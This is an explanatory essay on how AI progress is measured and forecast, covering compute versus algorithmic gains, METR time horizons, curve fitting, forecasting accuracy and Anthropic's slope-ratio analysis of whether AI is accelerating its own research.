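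Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching to transformers improves efficiency by a factor of 352. Changing from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds a factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 estimate. The first two changes, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold.

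A developer could therefore seem to make steady progress in methods just by training larger models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes a hypothetical world that adopts transformers in 2018 and afterwards only makes them bigger, yet whose methods would seem to improve every year when measured against LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models gains 63% a year relative to LSTMs. The same series gains nothing relative to ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them stays at about twofold. A yearly effect in a regression may thus come from growth in compute, in which case slower growth in compute would also slow the apparent progress in methods.

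The extrapolation is very long, so small errors in the exponents would change the 352 considerably. Researchers have also put much less effort into tuning LSTMs at large scale than transformers, which may make LSTMs look worse than they are. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

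### Small and large models in the MIT regression

If methods and compute interact in this way, the effect of compute may differ between small and large models. Mertens and colleagues give figures in their appendix that can be used to check this. They refitted their equation to the 122 models from major developers, and then to the smaller and larger halves of that group. The last two columns below apply the paper's conversion formula and the 3.7 powers of ten between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Standard errors are in brackets.

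| Sample | Compute coefficient | Last-period effect | Factor for shared progress | Log-odds from 3.7 powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 0.789 (0.192) | 0.692 (0.128) | 7.5 | 2.9 |
| Major developers, 122 models | 0.885 (0.142) | 0.307 (0.230) | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Their smaller models, 61 | 1.096 (0.240) | 0.257 (0.468) | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Their larger models, 61 | 0.467 (0.116) | 0.799 (0.271) | 51 | 1.7 |

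The last row is arguably the most relevant to the claim about the frontier, which concerns large models. With its coefficients, compute accounts for 1.7 of the 2.5 log-odds gained between the two frontier models, or about two-thirds, instead of more than the whole gain. Compute is still the largest single component, but the factor for shared progress rises from 7.5 to about 50. This greatly weakens the claim that better methods contributed little compared with scale.

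These figures are also imprecise. Moving the coefficient of 0.467 by one standard error in either direction changes the factor of 51 to about 23 or about 190. The difference between 0.467 and 1.096 is about 2.4 standard errors if the two estimates are independent. The standard errors are also unreliable because they are based on only seven developers in one half and ten in the other.

Errors in the compute figures may also have flattened the slope for large models. The regression probably overstates GPT-4.5's compute by a factor of 7 to 33, and it counts DeepSeek-V3's idle parameters. Overstating the compute of the largest models stretches the horizontal axis, so each tenfold increase in compute appears to add less. A refit with better figures might therefore give a slope above 0.467, but it would also shrink the 3.7 powers of ten. The appendix shows that the estimate of compute's contribution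 depends on which models are in the sample, but it does not settle how large that contribution was.

Mertens and colleagues defend using a single coefficient by showing that it did not change significantly between periods. That test compares earlier models with later ones, so it may not detect a coefficient that is more than twice as large for small models as for large ones in every period.

### What the compute figure leaves out

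Some influences on scores appear in no column of the data. Let z be one of them, with an effect γ on the log-odds. If z rises by p for each power of ten of compute and by q for each year, a regression without z estimates

compute coefficient = β + γp, and yearly effect = δ + γq,

where β and δ are the true values. The missing influence adds to the apparent effect of whatever it rises with.

#### Practice on the test

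Developers increasingly train models on material that resembles the benchmarks, which differs from leaking the actual questions and need not be cheating. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) corrected for this by fine-tuning every model on the same task-related examples before testing it. Before the correction, newer models scored higher on MMLU and grade-school mathematics than older models trained with equal compute. Most of that advantage disappeared after the fine-tuning. In a regression on the uncorrected scores, the effect of training on benchmark-like material would have appeared as progress in methods.

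Other evidence compares benchmarks by age. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) cites two studies in which OpenAI's models, after adjustment for difficulty, did significantly better on benchmarks that predated them than on later ones. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in a game engine, found no such pattern among recent models. It compared newer models' gains over older ones on 46 tasks from October 2025 and on 38 from April 2026. The gains did not differ detectably, but the interval was wide. Only the later tasks had published solutions, which could have offset the earlier tasks' longer exposure.

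#### Help from stronger models

The compute figure for a distilled model, such as Nvidia's Minitron 4B, leaves out the teacher's training. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. In a regression, that looks like a 30-fold improvement in methods, but it required training BERT first and would not help a developer go beyond its best existing model. Excluding distilled models, as Ho and colleagues did, works only if developers disclose their use of distillation.

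#### Reinforcement learning

*RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. By this account, 18 months of gains came entirely from post-training, mainly from more compute for reinforcement learning. Pre-training compute would then be almost the same for all these models, so a regression that counts only pre-training compute would attribute the whole improvement to the date or the developer, even though much of it came from compute. Epoch AI says too little is public about post-training compute to estimate a trend.

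#### Compute spent on answering

The same model can get a very different score if it has more time to work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this at the UK AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models from May 2025 to March 2026 between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt and let them submit answers repeatedly. In half the runs, the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right.

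| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
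| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The study used a generous scoring rule, counting a problem as solved if any submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the model got feedback on whether its answers were right, and 9 points without that feedback.

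Newer models usually made better use of large compute budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early as the budget grew, while the later ones generally kept improving. The measured progress between two generations therefore depends on the budget that the testers chose. A small budget can hide much of a new model's advantage. If testers raise the budget from year to year, the date effect in the regression includes gains that came from extra compute at answer time. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at equal budgets over a wide range.

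### Experiments that separate the causes

As the invented example shows, it would help to have models that combine one year's methods with another year's compute. Researchers can train models using old methods with modern amounts of compute, and the reverse, and can vary the data independently of both. Each model should get the same practice on the test tasks and the same budget for answering.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) comes closest to such an experiment. Patel and Han took one openly published training recipe and one public text collection for each stage of progress from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on all 49 combinations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the text from pages linked on Reddit to a heavily filtered web crawl. They judged the models by ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different texts are not comparable.

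At 10^19 FLOP, better data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, and better recipes the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. This supports Beren's argument in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the gains that compute doesn't explain. It also fits the modest gains that Gundlach and colleagues found from changes to transformers.

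Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But multiplying the separate compute factors does not give the combined gain. Together, the newest recipe and data were worth 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas the separate factors of 12.0 and 3.7 multiply to 44. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall: their combined changes were worth 7.9-fold, while the separate factors multiplied to 21.7. The share of the gain due to each improvement therefore depends on which others are already in place, although the compute factors reported from regressions are calculated as if it did not.

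The combined rate of 1.57 is well below the roughly threefold rate in the 2024 estimate. Patel and Han suggest several reasons, including gains that appear only in larger models. Filtering may matter most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for useless text, so the advantage of data over recipes could shrink or reverse at the frontier. The benchmarks also suit some text collections better than others. The Pile, which is varied and includes many scientific papers and a lot of code, did worse than the older Reddit-linked pages on tests written in ordinary web English.

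Comparing an old model with a new one shows the total gain but not its parts. Training nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, costs $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that this 600-fold saving is the product of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning methods, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from data, but many other splits would give the same total.

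Where experiments cost too much, Whitfill suggests looking for an event that changed developers' compute but not their methods, perhaps a late delivery of chips. Lasting chip shortages would be less suitable because they push developers to find more efficient methods.

The experiments so far used less than a ten-millionth of GPT-4.5's likely compute, and developers have little commercial reason to train an outdated recipe at full scale. Such a recipe might also fail at that scale. Patel and Han's version of the GPT-3 recipe was already unstable on one text collection in their small runs. They think many newer designs were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible. Lu (2026) likewise argues in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* that much of the engineering that made the compute affordable is hidden in the compute variable. If an old recipe fails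 at modern scale, the gain comes from compute and methods in combination and can't be divided into a percentage for each.

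## Which curve fits progress over time

A regression on release date measures how fast the combined effect of compute and methods has grown, without separating the two. The forecaster then has to choose a curve to extend. The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR rates each model by its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds half the time.

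### From task results to a time horizon

The method consists of two regressions. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model attempts each task in a large collection six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR also pays professionals to do the tasks and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

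METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are constants for that model. At a success rate of 50% the left side is 0, so log₂(t) = α/β and the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first estimates for the model, which were task lengths of 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The log-odds are 0 at the first length and 1.39 at the second, and the two lengths are 3.42 doublings apart. This gives β = 1.39/3.42 = 0.405 and α = 0.405 × log₂(289) = 3.31. The curve predicts a success rate of 71% on one-hour tasks and 33% on 16-hour tasks. It is fairly flat, since doubling the task length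 from 289 minutes lowers the success rate only from 50% to 40%.

The second regression fits a straight line to the logarithm of the leading models' horizons:

log₂(h) = a + b·d,

where h is the horizon, d is the release date in years and b is the number of doublings per year. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth. If the horizon doubles every m months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/m) a year, so a doubling time of 7 months means 3.3-fold growth and one of 3.6 months means tenfold growth. Release dates play no part in the first regression, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the method does not build exponential growth into the horizons.

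### How the doubling time has changed

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time now depended heavily on the starting year:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
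|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The new tasks made recent growth look faster because they lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for new ones. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The overall trend did not change, but METR reused the old estimates for all models from before 2023 instead of retesting them.

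METR published another update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

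Kinniment and colleagues report a capability index, the MCI, alongside the time horizons, and it has its own statistical model. A capability index, such as Epoch AI's ECI, does not have to convert ability into human working time. Nguyen and Fithian showed that this conversion can make little difference to the overall trend. They estimated each model's ability from its successes and failures on METR's tasks and plotted the abilities without converting them to minutes. After rescaling, the plot was almost identical to METR's chart.

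### When models outgrow the tasks

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks the model solves and tasks it fails. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

An invented example shows why the interval is so wide. Suppose a model solves 90% of the one-hour tasks, there are 20 eight-hour tasks and none longer, and the logistic curve passes through the model's success rates on the one-hour and eight-hour tasks.

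| Eight-hour tasks solved | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 8.0 hours |
| 11 of 20 | 9.9 hours |
| 12 of 20 | 12.8 hours |
| 13 of 20 | 18.1 hours |
| 14 of 20 | 29.5 hours |

One more success raises the estimate from 12.8 to 18.1 hours. Each further success adds more because the curve becomes flatter and crosses 50% further beyond the longest task. METR's real estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon was about as sensitive. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to about 8 or 20 hours.

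Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 1.1 tasks. The longest of these tasks take people about 30 hours. Timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and few experienced programmers can take a month away from their jobs. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in the January collection that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

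Saturation also makes the trend less certain, because the newest models are at the end of the line, where they affect its slope most. In April 2026, Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

METR compared the exponential with a straight line in minutes and with a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than either. An S-curve is harder to rule out, because its early part is nearly exponential. Its formula is

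h = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and t₀ is the date of the inflection point, when the curve is steepest and has reached half the ceiling. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, and the formula becomes

h ≈ L·e^(−k·t₀)·e^(k·t).

The early data therefore determine the growth rate k and the product L·e^(−k·t₀), but not the ceiling L and the inflection point t₀ separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later gives practically the same early curve.

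Dividing the S-curve by this exponential gives 1 − h/L. A model with a horizon of 12 hours would be 12% below the exponential if the ceiling were 100 hours, and 1.2% below it if the ceiling were 1,000 hours. METR's intervals typically extend by a factor of two or more in each direction, so neither gap would be visible in a single model's result. Combining results from many models would reveal a ceiling somewhat sooner, but only if the errors in their horizons were largely independent. METR says it does not fit an S-curve because small differences in the data can lead to very different ceilings.

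### An S-curve fitted in early 2026

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, University of Pennsylvania, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest of which was OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, before the paper was published. The mean squared error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

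This comparison favours the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues chose its constants to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR's regression minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two results are not directly comparable. When errors are measured in minutes, the newest models almost entirely determine the result, since misjudging GPT-4's horizon by a factor of two adds an error of only about five minutes. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so the 13-minute difference between the two fits is small compared with the uncertainty in the data.

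The S-curve's inflection point implies a ceiling. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. If the curve was halfway up at about 100 minutes, the ceiling was roughly 200 minutes. The next models far exceeded that, with Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, GPT-5.2 at about 6 hours and Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The interval for Opus 4.5 still included 200 minutes, but the interval for Opus 4.6 started at 5 hours, above the ceiling. METR had published its Opus 4.5 estimate in December 2025, two months before the paper, but the model was not among the 15.

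Ge and colleagues also fitted a formula with two S-curves:

h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d)),

where b is the capability of the base model, r is the added effect of training it to reason, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The reasoning term counts only for reasoning models. The idea is that a new technology can take over just as an older one levels off, so that overall growth looks exponential until the new technologies run out. In this fit, base capability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would do so in June 2026. The second date left room for further growth, but in November 2026 METR still found some capabilities on an exponential path, as Newsroom America reports.

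The case for the two-part formula includes a theorem about several equal S-curves, spaced evenly in time and multiplied together. Their product first grows exponentially, then grows at a falling rate as one curve after another levels off, and finally stops growing. METR's estimates show the growth rate rising since 2024, so this simplified version does not describe the recent data. The fitted version can produce a speed-up because its reasoning term begins with the first reasoning models.

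Ge and colleagues wrote that they were not offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are. The failure of their single S-curve does not refute that point, because the same data were consistent with a ceiling that the next few models exceeded.

### How long a trend should last

Scott Alexander discusses the same failed curve in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential must flatten eventually but objects to assuming that it will flatten just when someone analyses it. United Nations projections repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling off, but the rates kept falling. Official forecasts for solar power likewise showed growth levelling off, but it continued.

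Alexander would prefer to predict the end of a trend from its causes. An epidemiologist, for example, can use how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it to forecast when an epidemic will slow. For a trend that nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. A geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago is much more likely to erupt within the next hour than one that last erupted 100,000 years ago.

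In the version he uses, the chance that a trend of age a will end within another x years is

1 − a/(a + x).

If rapid AI progress began in 2019, it was seven years old in 2026, and the chance that it would end within two more years was 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

Lindy's Law gives different forecasts for different trends. The faster growth in time horizons that began in 2024 was about two years old in 2026, so the formula gives it a 50% chance of ending within another two years. The law is therefore a much stronger reason to expect AI to keep improving than to expect the recent doubling time to persist. Alexander uses it only as a default for people who treat AI as a black box. He asks anyone who expects an earlier plateau to explain why with a model that accounts for factors such as data centre growth and progress in methods.

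### A bend in 2024

A third option is a line with a bend, which lets the growth rate change once:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − t₀).

Here y is a capability index or the logarithm of the time horizon. The slope is b before the date t₀ and b + c after it, so the ratio of the new rate to the old is (b + c)/b. Epoch AI found such a bend in its Capabilities Index (ECI), with progress becoming roughly twice as fast in early 2024. METR's time horizons also grew faster from 2024 onwards. The ECI draws on many kinds of benchmark, so its similar speedup makes METR's choice of software tasks a less likely explanation for the change. The two results are only partly independent, however, because both measures cover many of the same models and developers have worked especially hard on programming.

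A line with a bend will always fit at least as well as a straight one, because it has two more adjustable numbers, c and t₀. Choosing the date that gives the best fit also makes a chance bend look more convincing. The bend's date is usually imprecise when only a few leading models come out each year. Here it falls several months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so it does not by itself show that reasoning caused the speed-up. A gradual acceleration could also look much like two straight lines.

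A forecaster can test a bend by checking whether the new slope continues, and the slope after this bend has continued for more than two years. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's own version of the index bends again and has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025.

### Objections to the human times

All of METR's horizons depend on how long people take to complete the tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin considers these times too unreliable for the chart to show much. METR's staff recruited the people mainly through their own professional networks and paid them by the hour, so slow workers earned more. The 97 tasks that supplied most of the chart's data averaged only about three successful attempts each.

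The pay scheme included bonuses for speed, which weaken this last objection. The fastest person on each task received a bonus equal to the full hourly rate multiplied by the average completion time. At $80 an hour, on a task that took four hours on average, an extra hour of work earned $80, while being the fastest earned $320. But someone with little hope of being the fastest still had a reason to work slowly.

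METR answers such doubts in general terms on its page about the measurements. The people it times are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible. METR agrees that its times are probably too long for experts who already know a project. It advises thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

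Errors in the human times affect the level of the horizons much more than their growth. If every time is too long by a factor of c, every horizon is too long by the same factor, and

log₂(c·h) = log₂(c) + log₂(h).

The trend line moves up without becoming steeper. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested less uniform errors by including the uncertainty from small numbers of attempts and from tasks that no one had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the time horizons were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

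The slope could be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to stronger people, because the recorded times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for short tasks. If, for example, recorded time grows as the power 0.8 of the time an average professional would need, each recorded doubling would represent 1.25 real doublings, and a doubling time of 7 months would become 5.6. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

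Witkin also objects to the tasks. About a third of the 35 task families that Witkin could check had public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Memorised solutions would raise all the horizons, and would make growth look too fast if newer models had memorised more of them. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the "messier" half of the tasks. METR accepts that models do worse on messier tasks and that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs.

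### Whether human time measures difficulty

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis reject the time horizon itself as a measure in *The latest AI scaling graph*. People take longer to count the words in a longer passage, but that extra time is a poor guide to how hard the task is for a computer. They think one could assemble a set of reasonable tasks that take people 30 seconds and another of tasks that take 20 minutes, and find that GPT-4 gets half of each right. GPT-4's four-minute horizon would then reflect METR's choice of tasks more than the model's ability. They also object to applying the trend to other fields, since developers may have trained their models especially on software.

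METR does not claim that a horizon applies to all work. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons themselves differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Even within METR's own set of tasks, the time a task takes people leaves much of the variation in model success unexplained. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, which was close to its horizon at the time, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

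Nguyen and Fithian tested how well human time predicts difficulty on METR's tasks. They replaced log₂(t) in the logistic formula with a flexible curve that could rise at different rates for short and long tasks but was the same for every model. Difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. The flexible version also predicted results better than METR's formula on task families left out of the fit.

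This supports Marcus and Davis on GPT-4, because GPT-4's four-minute horizon lies in the flat region, where a small change in ability changes the horizon a lot. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in horizon. But the objection is much weaker for METR's collection as a whole, where the time humans take predicts difficulty well. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could be flat or steep again for tasks longer than the roughly 30 hours their data covers. If it were flat there, small gains in ability would produce very large gains in time horizon.

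### The forecasting record

Before METR had tested Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, one forecaster predicted their time horizons from other benchmarks. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks to the ECI's data, refitted the index, and regressed the logarithm of the horizon on the new index, using eight models from 2025. The formula matched the horizons of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 very well. It predicted a far longer horizon for Opus 4.6 than for GPT-5.3-Codex, mostly because of one high score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2.

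Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. Adding this one model to the fit lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. In the new fit, GPT-5.3-Codex was slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led with a predicted horizon of 11 hours. The predictions changed even though the earlier fit had closely matched eight known horizons, because the estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks depended on very few models.

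Extending the old trend line also gave forecasts that were too low. In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that, at the 2019 to 2025 growth rate, the best horizon would rise from about 5 hours to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend continued. About a month later, Cotra found her forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative".

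*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared a wider range of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Many of these forecasts came from a panel that Todd had joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
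| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

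Todd gives two reasons why he forecast too little progress. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also judged gains in percentage points. In log-odds, a rise from 2% to 4% (0.71) is close to a rise from 10% to 20% (0.81) and much larger than a rise from 10% to 12% (0.20). A forecaster who expects the same number of points each year will therefore predict too little progress while scores are low.

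One mistake about the growth rate after 2024 could have caused many of these misses, so they are not independent. Some forecasts were also too high. Todd found that the heads of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic, and he thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue may be too high as well. The scenario *AI 2027*, which assumed progress would keep accelerating, was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as it described.

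## What caused the faster progress since late 2025

Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR, which spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, thinks most of this acceleration now comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The 1.9 figure comes from a regression whose only predictor is the date, so evidence for any particular cause has to come from elsewhere.

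### Anthropic's index and the slope ratio

Anthropic introduced the measurement in April 2026 in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners because of its hacking skills. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and Anthropic wanted to know how close it was to that threshold.

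Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have been scored on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores.

To measure acceleration, Anthropic plots its models' AECI against time. It includes only models that beat all its earlier ones, and uses each model's best-scoring reasoning setting. It then fits a line with one bend, at a date called the breakpoint. The slope ratio is the slope after the breakpoint divided by the slope before it.

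Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months before Mythos Preview, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. The earlier slopes are almost identical, so the ratios differ because of the later slopes, which depend on very few models, and in the second case on a single new one.

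Anthropic uses the ratio mainly to rule out acceleration. It reasons that if scores are not rising faster than before, AI cannot have sped up progress, and if they are, someone needs to find out why. The first inference assumes that nothing else slowed progress. If research problems got harder, for example, help from AI could offset the slowdown and leave the slope unchanged.

### Five months ahead of the trend

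Anthropic gave more exact figures when it released its next model, Claude Opus 4.7. A line fitted to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above that line, which at that rate puts it about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, is 1.0 point above the line, or about one month ahead, which Anthropic considers normal scatter.

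A slope measured over a short period depends heavily on timing. The line rises by 2.3 points in the 61 days between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Adding the extra 5.8 makes 8.1 points in two months, or 48 a year, which is 3.6 times the old rate. If Anthropic had announced the same model 30 days later, the rate would have been 2.4 times the old one.

Eight points are enough to estimate a slope, but they give only a rough idea of how far the next model is likely to fall from the line. If the eight models came out at regular intervals and typically miss the line by s points, the 95% prediction interval for the next one is about 3.1s in either direction. (This is 2.45, the cut-off for a line fitted to eight points, times 1.27, which allows for the uncertainty in extending the line.) Mythos Preview's 5.8-point gap from the line would be outside the interval only if s were below 1.9. Anthropic may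 be right that the old trend is steady enough for a real departure to stand out.

Mythos Preview's score was uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure such a strong model precisely. Anthropic calculated its error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. These bars are probably too narrow, because for a simple average, leaving out a random fifth of the tests produces only half as much spread as drawing a new set of tests would. The bars also don't account for chance variation in how well a particular training run turns out.

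Anthropic chose the breakpoints when it already knew about the jump. It placed them at the last three models, a fixed rule that is better than searching for the date that gives the steepest bend. But any rule that looks for a bend just before the newest model will produce a high ratio whenever that model does well. Anthropic checked for this by repeating the analysis as of each earlier release, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend. This is the right check, but the system card gives no figures from it.

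Keeping only record-setting models also favours a high ratio. Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview, so it did not count towards the slope ratio, even though it was evidence that the old trend was continuing. A model on the old trend line would have had to come out more than five months after Mythos Preview to count. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* depends less on the analyst's choices. It fits eight curve shapes to points selected in four ways, one of which includes all the main numbered releases, whether or not they set a record.

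### Why Anthropic credited its researchers

In April, Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but denied that AI had doubled the pace. It interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they said the AI models of the time had not helped them much. Anthropic called these interviews its most direct evidence and also the hardest to share, because the gains are secret.

Another reason was that the slope up to Mythos Preview could reflect help only from earlier models, so it doesn't measure how much Mythos Preview would speed up work on its successors. Anthropic had also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed, and in some cases the model had carried out an idea that a person had specified.

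The remaining reason concerns the productivity of technical staff, who estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Research progress rises by less than productivity because it also requires compute to test ideas. Anthropic estimated that doubling the rate of progress would take a productivity uplift about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold. If progress is proportional to researchers' productivity raised to a power e, then 40^e = 2, which gives e = 0.19. A fourfold uplift would then make progress only 4^0.19, or 1.3, times as fast. If e were 0.4, the same uplift would make progress 1.7 times as fast, and an uplift of less than sixfold would double it. The conclusion depends heavily on e, and the system card gives no value for it.

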